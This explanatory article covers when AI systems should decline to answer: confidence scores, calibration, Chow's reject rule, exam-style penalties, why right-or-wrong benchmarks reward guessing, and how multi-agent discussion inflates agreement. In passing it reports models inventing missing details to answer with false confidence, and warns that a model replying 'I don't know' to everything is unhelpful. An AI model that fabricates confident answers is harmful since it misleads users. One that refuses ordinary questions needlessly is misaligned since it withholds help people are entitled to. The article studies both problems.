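# Abstention in AI systems: when declining to answer improves decisions, and what group discussion does to it

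## What it means for an AI system to abstain

An AI system abstains when it returns no answer to a question, either because its answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no answer. For example, a model that reads breast scans might find no sign of cancer in one and put the chance that this reading is right at 60%. It can report the scan as normal, return no reading, or pass the scan to a doctor. If the 60% is accurate, reporting every such scan as normal means getting about 40 in 100 wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one.

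Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands used old records to simulate passing the doubtful scans on to radiologists. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, they set their thresholds on half of 41,469 screening exams and tested the scheme on the other half. The model alone classified the 38% of exams where its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 for ordinary double reading, so it would have reduced the reading work by more than a third with almost no loss in detection.

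### Refusal, hedging and deferral

Researchers use the word "abstention" loosely. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as "the refusal to answer a query", which includes a chatbot declining to help with a crime. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on 20 datasets, excludes safety and policy refusals but counts answers with caveats as abstentions. A narrower definition works better for asking whether abstention improves decisions. In this sense, a system abstains when it returns no answer for reasons related to whether an answer would be correct.

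A system refuses when it declines a request because of the request's content, regardless of what the system knows. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, which a model may decline even if it has everything it needs to write one. Questions of opinion, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, are a borderline case. Wen and colleagues list requests for a model's personal opinions under human values, alongside safety and privacy, while Kirichenko and colleagues list subjective questions among those with no definite answer. Abstention and refusal may be worded identically, so the distinction depends on the system's reason for declining. It abstains if it withholds a verdict because no verdict is correct for everyone, and refuses if its operator has ruled the topic out.

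Abstaining and refusing may also be related inside the model. Itai and colleagues compared a model's internal activations on questions it should decline and matching questions it should answer, separately for ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. Each comparison gave a direction in the activations, and pushing the model along one of these directions also changed how often it declined the other kinds. If that holds for models larger than the small ones they tested, training a model to refuse less could also make it abstain less, though this is an inference.

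A hedge is an answer with a warning attached, such as "Probably normal, but have it checked." A patient can act on it, and a later biopsy can prove it wrong. Wen and colleagues use the term partial abstention for a reply of the form "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". If a definite answer follows the disclaimer, the reply is a hedge, because someone can mark it right or wrong. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) lets its automatic judge count a reply with enough caveats as an abstention, which produces a higher abstention rate than counting only missing answers.

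Deferral is abstention that passes the case to another specified decision maker, human or machine. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) combines a classifier with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle the case. Plain abstention needs only an estimate of the model's own chance of error, but deferral also needs an estimate of the other decision maker's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates this with a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would take over is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

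In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialised models at the e-commerce company Shopify to tell a coordinating model why they could not handle a request. A model that names another specialist to which the request belongs is deferring, whereas one that reports missing information is abstaining, because no other specialist could do better. Some handovers do not result from doubt. In the screening simulation of *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the radiologist received the scans that the AI classed as suspicious as well as those it was unsure about. Passing on the suspicious scans is ordinary triage, since the reason is what the AI found in them.

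### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

A system may not know an answer that exists, as when a model cannot say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Other questions cannot be answered as asked. One example in the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out. The benchmark also covers questions that rest on a false premise, questions nobody has settled, questions whose answer may have changed since the model was trained, matters of personal viewpoint, and questions where the asker's intention is unclear.

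Research on classifiers, the models that sort inputs into fixed categories, divides these cases somewhat differently. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates "novelty rejection", where an input is too unlike the training examples, from "ambiguity rejection", where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and category. Ambiguity can arise because the categories overlap, as when two patients have identical measurements but different diseases. More training data of the same kind does not help in that case, because the measurement that would tell the patients apart is missing, like the dog's weight. Ambiguity can also arise because the model is too simple for the task, so the two schemes match only roughly.

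The distinction matters because guessing can be sensible in one situation and useless in the other. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model with no idea which one is correct still has a one in four chance of being right, so it should guess if wrong answers carry no penalty. If none of the options is correct, every guess is wrong. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) therefore uses separate instructions for the two situations, one to abstain if unsure and one to abstain if no option is correct.

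Whether it helps to hand a question on or ask for more detail depends on who has the missing information. If a model has no record of a novel, a librarian can name the author without further detail from the reader. But a vet cannot give the right dose without knowing the dog's weight, so the owner has to be asked. Even a bare "I don't know" can mislead. Itai and colleagues ask who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist, and treat the question as one beyond the model's knowledge. The question also has a false premise, and answering "I don't know who wrote it" leaves the reader believing that the book exists.

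A single measure of confidence identifies only some of the cases in which a model should abstain. If a question about a dose omits the dog's weight, a model can assume 20 kg without saying so, correctly calculate 100 mg from that assumption, and report high confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues observed reasoning models inventing missing context like this and then answering definitively.

### Where confidence scores come from

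A confidence score is a number a system uses to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. The system abstains when an answer's score is below a set value, called the abstention threshold.

A classifier assigns each category a probability, and the highest of these can serve as the score. The Dutch researchers found that the raw probability of cancer was a poor guide to certainty, so they computed a separate uncertainty figure from it. One 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer had a malignancy score of 40, too low for the model alone to recall her, but her uncertainty was 0.86, high enough that her scan would have gone to the radiologists. A 52-year-old woman with cancer had a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. The simulated scheme would have missed her cancer, because abstention can only catch errors that the score flags.

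One can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the figure tends to be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are overconfident whether their answers are right or wrong, and that their confidence generally does not clearly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

One can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed from the start on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. No threshold on agreement can separate them from the 646 correct ones, because all 746 have the maximum score.

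### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 when the answer is correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two sides of this equation.

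Ranking is a different property, which concerns only whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

A score can have either property without the other. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the point with two answers; ten make it easier to see. Suppose five are right and five are wrong:

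| | Score on the right answers | Score on the wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Score B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |

Score A ranks every correct answer above every wrong one but is badly calibrated, since answers marked 95% are never right. A threshold of 0.97 gives five answers, all correct. But someone who takes the scores at face value and sets the threshold at 0.90 gets all ten answers, half of them wrong. Score B is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention, because any threshold accepts either all the answers or none.

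So abstention first needs scores that rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct. Calibration then helps with choosing the threshold. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that a threshold on a calibrated score sets a minimum expected accuracy for the answers that pass it. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a bad ranking, which no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can repair. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had become worse calibrated even as their error rates fell, and that dividing their raw outputs by a single fitted number ("temperature scaling") often fixed the problem.

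Published comparisons that report only calibration error can therefore hide the difference that matters, which is how well each signal separates questions by success rate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement among samples, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Yet agreement was more than twice as good at sorting questions into groups with different success rates. The two calibration errors were measured on somewhat different questions, so the comparison between them is approximate.

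Even a good confidence score describes a group of answers. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one system got 6 of 819 answers wrong at a confidence of 0.97 or more. That is an excellent record, but the score doesn't help anyone find the six errors. Likewise, the woman in the breast scan example either has cancer or does not, and the 60% describes the group of scans that receive that score.

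### Counting answers

Suppose a system must answer 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its forced-choice accuracy is 70%. When it is allowed to abstain on the same questions, it answers 60 and gets 54 of those right. Its coverage, the share of all questions it answers, is 60%. Its selective accuracy, the share of answered questions it gets right, is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Its selective risk, the share of answered questions it gets wrong, is 10%.

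The 40 questions it left alone include 24 that it would have got wrong and 16 that it would have got right. Those 16 are the price of the higher accuracy. Selective accuracy without coverage says little, since a system that answers ten questions and gets nine right also reaches 90%. (In some statistical work, including *From Debate to Decision* (2026), "coverage" means something else: how often a set of candidate answers contains the correct one.)

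### Groups of agents

An agent is one model instance that gives its own answer within a group. The agents in a group can be copies of one model or different models. In an independent vote, the agents answer without seeing one another's answers, and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers into one result. In a discussion, the agents see one another's answers or reasons for one or more rounds and may revise their own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) compares a majority vote on the agents' initial answers with a majority vote taken after each agent has seen the others' solutions and been asked to update its answer. Many procedures combine independent voting with discussion. In one variant from *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), every agent drafts a solution alone before communicating with the others.

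"Independent" answers are produced separately, but they can still contain the same errors. Copies of one model share the mistakes they learned in training, which probably explains many of those 100 unanimous wrong answers on MedQA. Discussion adds other ways to reach agreement. Wang and colleagues compare it to a panel of physicians who end up unanimous. One of them may have found the decisive evidence, or they may all have shared a misconception from the beginning, and the final tally would be the same in both cases.

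This is a practical problem for abstention, because a group can use disagreement as its signal to abstain. For example, five agents might return an answer only when at least four of them agree. Anything that increases agreement then raises coverage, even if it doesn't make the answers more accurate. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents raised accuracy over the initial majority vote by about one percentage point on two of three models, and the gain on the third was inconclusive. On every model, however, debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer. Some other experiments report better results from discussion, and some report worse. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from these conflicting reports. Few studies directly measure abstention before and after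 discussion, so much of the argument has to rely on agreement and accuracy.

The claim at issue is that agents who discuss a question abstain less without becoming more accurate. For example, suppose agents voting independently answer 60 of 100 questions and get 54 right, but would get 70 right if forced to answer all 100. After discussion they answer 85, and would still get 70 right if forced to answer them all. At most 70 of their 85 answers can then be right, so their selective accuracy, the share of given answers that are right, falls from 90% to at most about 82%.

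## When declining is better than answering

An AI system should abstain when answering would do more harm on average than not answering. C. K. Chow turned this into an exact rule for pattern-recognition systems in 1957 and developed it further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule depends only on the probability that the answer is right and how much harm abstaining does relative to an error.

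### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is no greater than d, which is the same as

p ≥ 1 − d.

If d = 0.2, five abstentions do as much harm as one error, and the threshold is 0.8. Suppose a system has 100 answers that each have a 70% chance of being right. Giving them all would produce about 30 errors, while withholding them all would do as much harm as 20 errors, so the system should abstain. If each answer had a 90% chance of being right, giving them all would produce only about 10 errors, so the system should answer. At exactly 80%, the expected harm is the same either way.

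If d is high enough, a classifier should never abstain. When there are only two categories, the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so any d above 0.5 is high enough.

Because the rule withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer abstentions. Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. For example, suppose lowering the threshold from 0.81 to 0.79 lets through 50 more answers in every 1,000. Each has about an 80% chance of being right, so about 10 will be wrong. Adding up such steps, starting from the strictest threshold, gives the total number of errors without anyone checking the answers. This works only if the probabilities are accurate.

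Some errors do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose that missing a cancer has a loss of 20, recalling a healthy woman has a loss of 1, and referring the scan to a radiologist has a loss of 0.5. If a scan has a 10% chance of showing cancer, the expected loss is 2 for reporting it as normal and 0.9 for recalling the woman. The model should refer the scan, even though "normal" has a 90% chance of being right. With these losses, it should refer every scan whose chance of showing cancer is between 2.5% and 50%.

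### The exam version

Researchers who test language models usually express the costs as exam marks. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

For λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A hundred answers at 75% accuracy earn 75 points and lose 25 × 3 = 75, for a total of zero, the same as abstaining. The total is 20 points at 80% accuracy and −20 at 70%.

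This is Chow's rule in different units. An abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + λ less, so abstaining loses 1/(1 + λ) as many points as an error. Chow's d = 0.2 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 4. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes prompts with a penalty of 100, under which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

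### What the rule assumes

The 100-question example from the previous section is enough to test the rule's premises. The table compares answering everything and abstaining on the 40 least confident answers with two new cases, abstaining on 40 random questions and never answering.

| | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
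| Abstains when least confident | 54 | 6 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| Abstains at random | 42 | 18 | 42 | 24 | −12 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Declining can improve the score only if errors are penalized more than abstentions. If both score the same, as in the λ = 0 column, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Confident abstention then loses 16 points, one for each right answer it withholds. It also avoids 24 errors, so it raises the score once the penalty exceeds 16/24, or two thirds of a point. More generally, withholding a set of answers raises the score when the share that would have been right is below λ/(1 + λ). Here that share is 16 out of 40, or 40%.

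The confidence score must also separate right answers from wrong ones. Random abstention removes both in proportion, so coverage falls from 100% to 60% while selective accuracy stays at 70% (42 out of 60). Random abstention does improve the score at λ = 3, from −20 to −12, but only because this system loses points on average when it answers, so never answering would improve the score more.

Setting the threshold at 1 − d also requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, a model that labels satellite images might be right 70% of the time when it reports "forest" at 80%, but 90% of the time when it reports "wheat" at 80%. A single threshold would accept too many wrong "forest" labels and reject too many correct "wheat" labels.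 The paper instead sets a separate threshold for each category, which worked better than a single threshold in its tests on remote-sensing images.

Finally, someone has to know how much harm wrong answers and abstentions do. Suppose a designer assumes a penalty of 1 point per error when the true penalty is 9. The system will give an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, because the expected gain appears to be 0.2 points, but the true expected result is a loss of 3 points. The opposite mistake does less damage per question but is harder to notice. A system built for a penalty of 9 withholds an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, and if the true penalty is 1, it gives up an expected 0.6 points. If the question passes to a person, the designer also has to count that person's time and mistakes against abstaining.

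A model can have a threshold in practice even when nobody has set one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o the option to abstain without specifying a threshold, and found that the model was as likely to answer as to abstain when its calibrated confidence was 77%. By the exam formula, that threshold would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points. The right penalty is probably lower for a trivia question and surely much higher for a drug dose.

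### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

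Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen or has seen too rarely. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

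Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure will have higher expected accuracy than the one that abstains.

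Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that appear on popular leaderboards or have their own. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose between training data, methods and finished models, so a technique that replaces errors with abstentions can seem to make a model worse.

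OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page accompanying the paper, illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three columns of figures below come from that page, and the last two follow from them.

| | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score per 100 at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | −4 |
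| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model. But it makes almost three times as many errors, so a penalty above about 0.04 points per error would put the newer model ahead. At a penalty of 1 point per error, both models score below zero, which is worse than a program that always replies "I don't know". The newer model abstains far more often than o4-mini, but still not enough by that standard.

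These are two different models, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) helps show this with a later experiment that ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again, with and without an instruction that only right answers earn credit. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. With it, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

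GPT-5-mini therefore answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, its guesses on the questions it had previously declined were right less than 10% of the time. Abstaining on those questions scores better than guessing if the penalty for a wrong answer is above roughly 0.1.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the exam rule with the penalty chosen to give a threshold of t. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams use similar scoring, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

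Adding penalties to tests is an old idea, but telling the model about them is less common. Doing so addresses the premise that someone must know how serious an error is. In the 2026 paper's example, inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the question doesn't state the penalty, the grader has to choose it, and a model can lose points for a different but reasonable view of how serious an error is. If the question does state it, one model can in principle do well at every threshold, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

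Kalai and colleagues also want these rules in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if every prominent benchmark still rewarded guessing.

In the 2026 paper, the researchers tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's normal answers with those it gave using a simple method for catching errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 and the researchers scored the answers accordingly, the method raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

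Stating the penalty also helped without the error-catching method. At a penalty of 1, including the rule in the prompt raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero when they answered normally.

### Objections to the argument

The argument is weakest where it moves from how benchmarks are scored to how models behave. The proof shows that guessing raises a score, and the survey shows that most of the benchmarks examined use that kind of score, but neither shows how much less models would guess if the scoring changed. OpenAI itself accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers can evidently resist the incentive to guess, since OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA, with a small loss of accuracy,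 while most scoreboards still rewarded guessing.

Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, warned against overcorrecting, because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything is not very useful, IBM Think reported. She also expects hallucinations to persist under better scoring and wants separate checks on whether evidence supports an answer. Her first point concerns where to set d, since with no penalty for abstaining, a model should abstain unless the answer is certain.

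Changing the scores during pretraining would be riskier than changing a benchmark. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of both papers, told IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong next word might reduce overall performance, because researchers do not fully understand why the current method works so well.

The proposal also tests a somewhat artificial skill. Users rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A good assistant has to work out for itself that a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film date, and a test that states the penalty does not measure that ability. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also ignores useful hedges and the difference between a small mistake and a dangerous one.

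### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The proposal assumes that a model can compare its chance of being right with the threshold in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of training. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, in which an abstention earns t points. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%.

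Changing the threshold had almost no effect on abstention, and the wording of the instruction mattered much more. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never lead to more answers.

A model that abstains at all these thresholds may still be following the rule, since it would be correct to do so if it gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. So Moon also ran a test that supplied the probability. The model saw one of its own answers with a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and had to decide whether to give that answer. In this example, it should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. Two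 larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to estimate for themselves how likely their answers were to be correct, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

These models are far smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did abstain more at higher thresholds. The two results are compatible if stronger models respond to the stated penalty, but too little. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models responded too little. They kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores fell well below zero, especially on difficult benchmarks. Telling the models to use their own stated confidence to avoid the penalty did not fix this.

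Training might work better than prompting, since a model that maximised its expected reward under the stated rule would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues had earlier tried training one model on many thresholds, and it did not learn a consistent strategy. They attributed this to noise from varying the threshold during training.

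Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. Training on four thresholds produced a more sensible pattern, with 64% of questions answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, though this was a single training run.

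Code can make the decision instead of the model. Moon had the 12 small models answer every question, asked them separately whether each answer was right, and used questions with known answers to convert the replies into probabilities. Code then applied the threshold to those probabilities. At t = 0.5, where an error loses one point, this method scored about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 when the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line. The code accepted 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right.

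That advantage was not clear at t = 0.75, where the two methods' results were too close to tell apart. It also depended on having accurate probabilities for the questions being asked. When Moon fitted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another set about more obscure facts, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than never answering.

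## How classifiers are given an option to abstain

In one of Moon's experiments, language models answered every question and separate code selected which answers to release. Engineers have built abstaining classifiers in a similar way for decades. The network assigns every input to a category, and a separate rule, the selection function, determines whether the system returns that category or nothing. The simplest selection function compares a confidence score with a threshold.

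### A threshold on the top probability

A common confidence score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top category. If a photo gets 0.62 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.08 for "deer", a system with a threshold of 0.7 abstains.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared this score with one from Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more computation. The network processes the same image many times with random units switched off, and confidence is low if the top category's probability varies a lot between runs. The two scores did almost equally well on two collections of small images, but the simple score was clearly better on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos. When the network answered for 60% of the ImageNet images, its error rate was 10% with the simple score and more than 20% with the Monte Carlo dropout score. Geifman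 and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why the top probability works so well.

### Training the network to abstain

A network trained to classify every case is partly fitted to cases on which the system will later abstain. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) compare this to an exam with ten questions, one on each topic of the course, from which students choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

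SelectiveNet is a network with three outputs that share the same earlier layers. The first output gives the category. The second gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers if this number is above 0.5. The third is used only during training, when it classifies every training image, including those the system would decline. Without it, the network would be fitted to a subset of images before it had learned useful features, and this would tend to be the wrong subset.

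A network trained only to avoid errors on the cases it answers could succeed by answering almost nothing. The training loss for the first two outputs therefore includes a target coverage c:

loss = selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32. If the target coverage is 80% and the network answers 70% of the training images, the second term adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 to the loss. When coverage is 80% or more, the term adds nothing, so the network can lower its loss only by classifying better or by making better choices about which images to answer.

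With a coverage target of 75%, SelectiveNet answered 80% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories. An ordinary network missed the target by more, answering only 64%, when the researchers set its threshold on the training images. An engineer can easily correct the coverage without labels by running the network on some fresh images, sorting them by score and placing the threshold where 75% of them pass.

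After that correction, the error rates on the answered CIFAR-10 images were:

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Threshold on the top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate is 18% lower than the simple threshold's, or about 15 fewer errors on 8,000 answered images. Most of the improvement comes from abstaining at all, since the simple threshold alone cuts the error rate from 6.79% to 1.05%. SelectiveNet also needs a new training run for each target coverage.

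Later tests make even the small advantage doubtful. In one set of results from *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), SelectiveNet had an error rate of 7.1% at a target coverage of 90%, compared with 6.4% for the simple threshold, each with a margin of about half a point.

### Why selective classifiers fall short of the ideal

An ideal selective classifier would answer every question it gets right before answering any that it gets wrong. The system from the earlier 100-question example would get 70 right if it answered everything. At 60% coverage, an ideal version would have a selective accuracy of 100%, 10 points higher than the actual system's 90%. At 80% coverage, even the ideal version would get 10 answers wrong, so its selective accuracy would be 70/80, or 87.5%.

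In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) derive an upper limit on this gap by adding up its possible causes. Some of the gap is unavoidable because the input doesn't determine the answer, as with the two patients who have identical measurements but different diseases. A model that is too simple for the task makes errors that a better one would avoid. The confidence score may also rank wrong answers above right ones. A small validation set makes the measurements noisy, and imperfect training or a change in the data can also widen the gap.

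Developers often try to improve abstention by improving calibration, but this mostly doesn't change how answers are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot tested three network designs on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved calibration on all three but left the gap largely unchanged. With more than two categories, it can reorder some answers, but the effect is small. Some calibration methods can make abstention worse. If a method sorts scores into a few bins, 0.81 and 0.89 may both become 0.85, and the system can no longer answer the second case and abstain on the first.

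The largest improvement came from training five networks from different random starting points, averaging their probabilities for each category, and using the highest average as the confidence score. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.9, neither category can average more than 0.5. Two images that a single network would have scored the same can therefore get different confidence scores if the networks disagree more about one of them.

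Developers can also train a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the score's ranking of answers can be improved.

The list of causes is less useful for working out how much each contributes, because a change such as using a larger network often both reduces errors and ranks them better. The main experiments covered only images and artificial data. The analysis also counts every error as equally bad, which would not suit breast screening.

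### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An engineer who wants at most 1% of the returned answers to be wrong could test a threshold on validation cases, which are labelled cases that the network did not see in training. A threshold might keep the error rate below 1% on those cases by luck, and the 2017 method of Geifman and El-Yaniv accounts for this.

In the simplest case, the engineer fixes one threshold in advance. The classifier answers 299 of the validation cases and gets them all right. If its true selective risk were b, the probability of this happening would be (1 − b)²⁹⁹. For b = 1%, that is

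0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

or just under 5%, and for any higher risk it is lower still. A classifier with a risk of 1% or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. With 298 cases, the probability would be slightly above 5%. Only answered cases count, so at 60% coverage the engineer would need about 500 labelled cases to get 299 answers.

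If the classifier makes k errors in m answered cases, the upper limit on its risk is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the probability of making at most k errors when the true risk is b. C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m answers are wrong, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, here 5%. A single error in 299 answers raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. With one error, the engineer needs 473 answered cases to bring the limit back below 1%.

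Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm starts in the middle of the range, then moves to a looser threshold if the limit is low enough and a stricter one if it isn't. With 1,000 labelled cases this takes ten steps, so the algorithm splits the 5% chance of failure evenly, allowing 0.5% for each step. A threshold that produces no errors then needs 528 answered cases to pass, instead of 299.

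*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for decisions made by language models, instead picks candidate thresholds on one half of the labelled data and tests them on the other half, from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, each test can use the full allowance.

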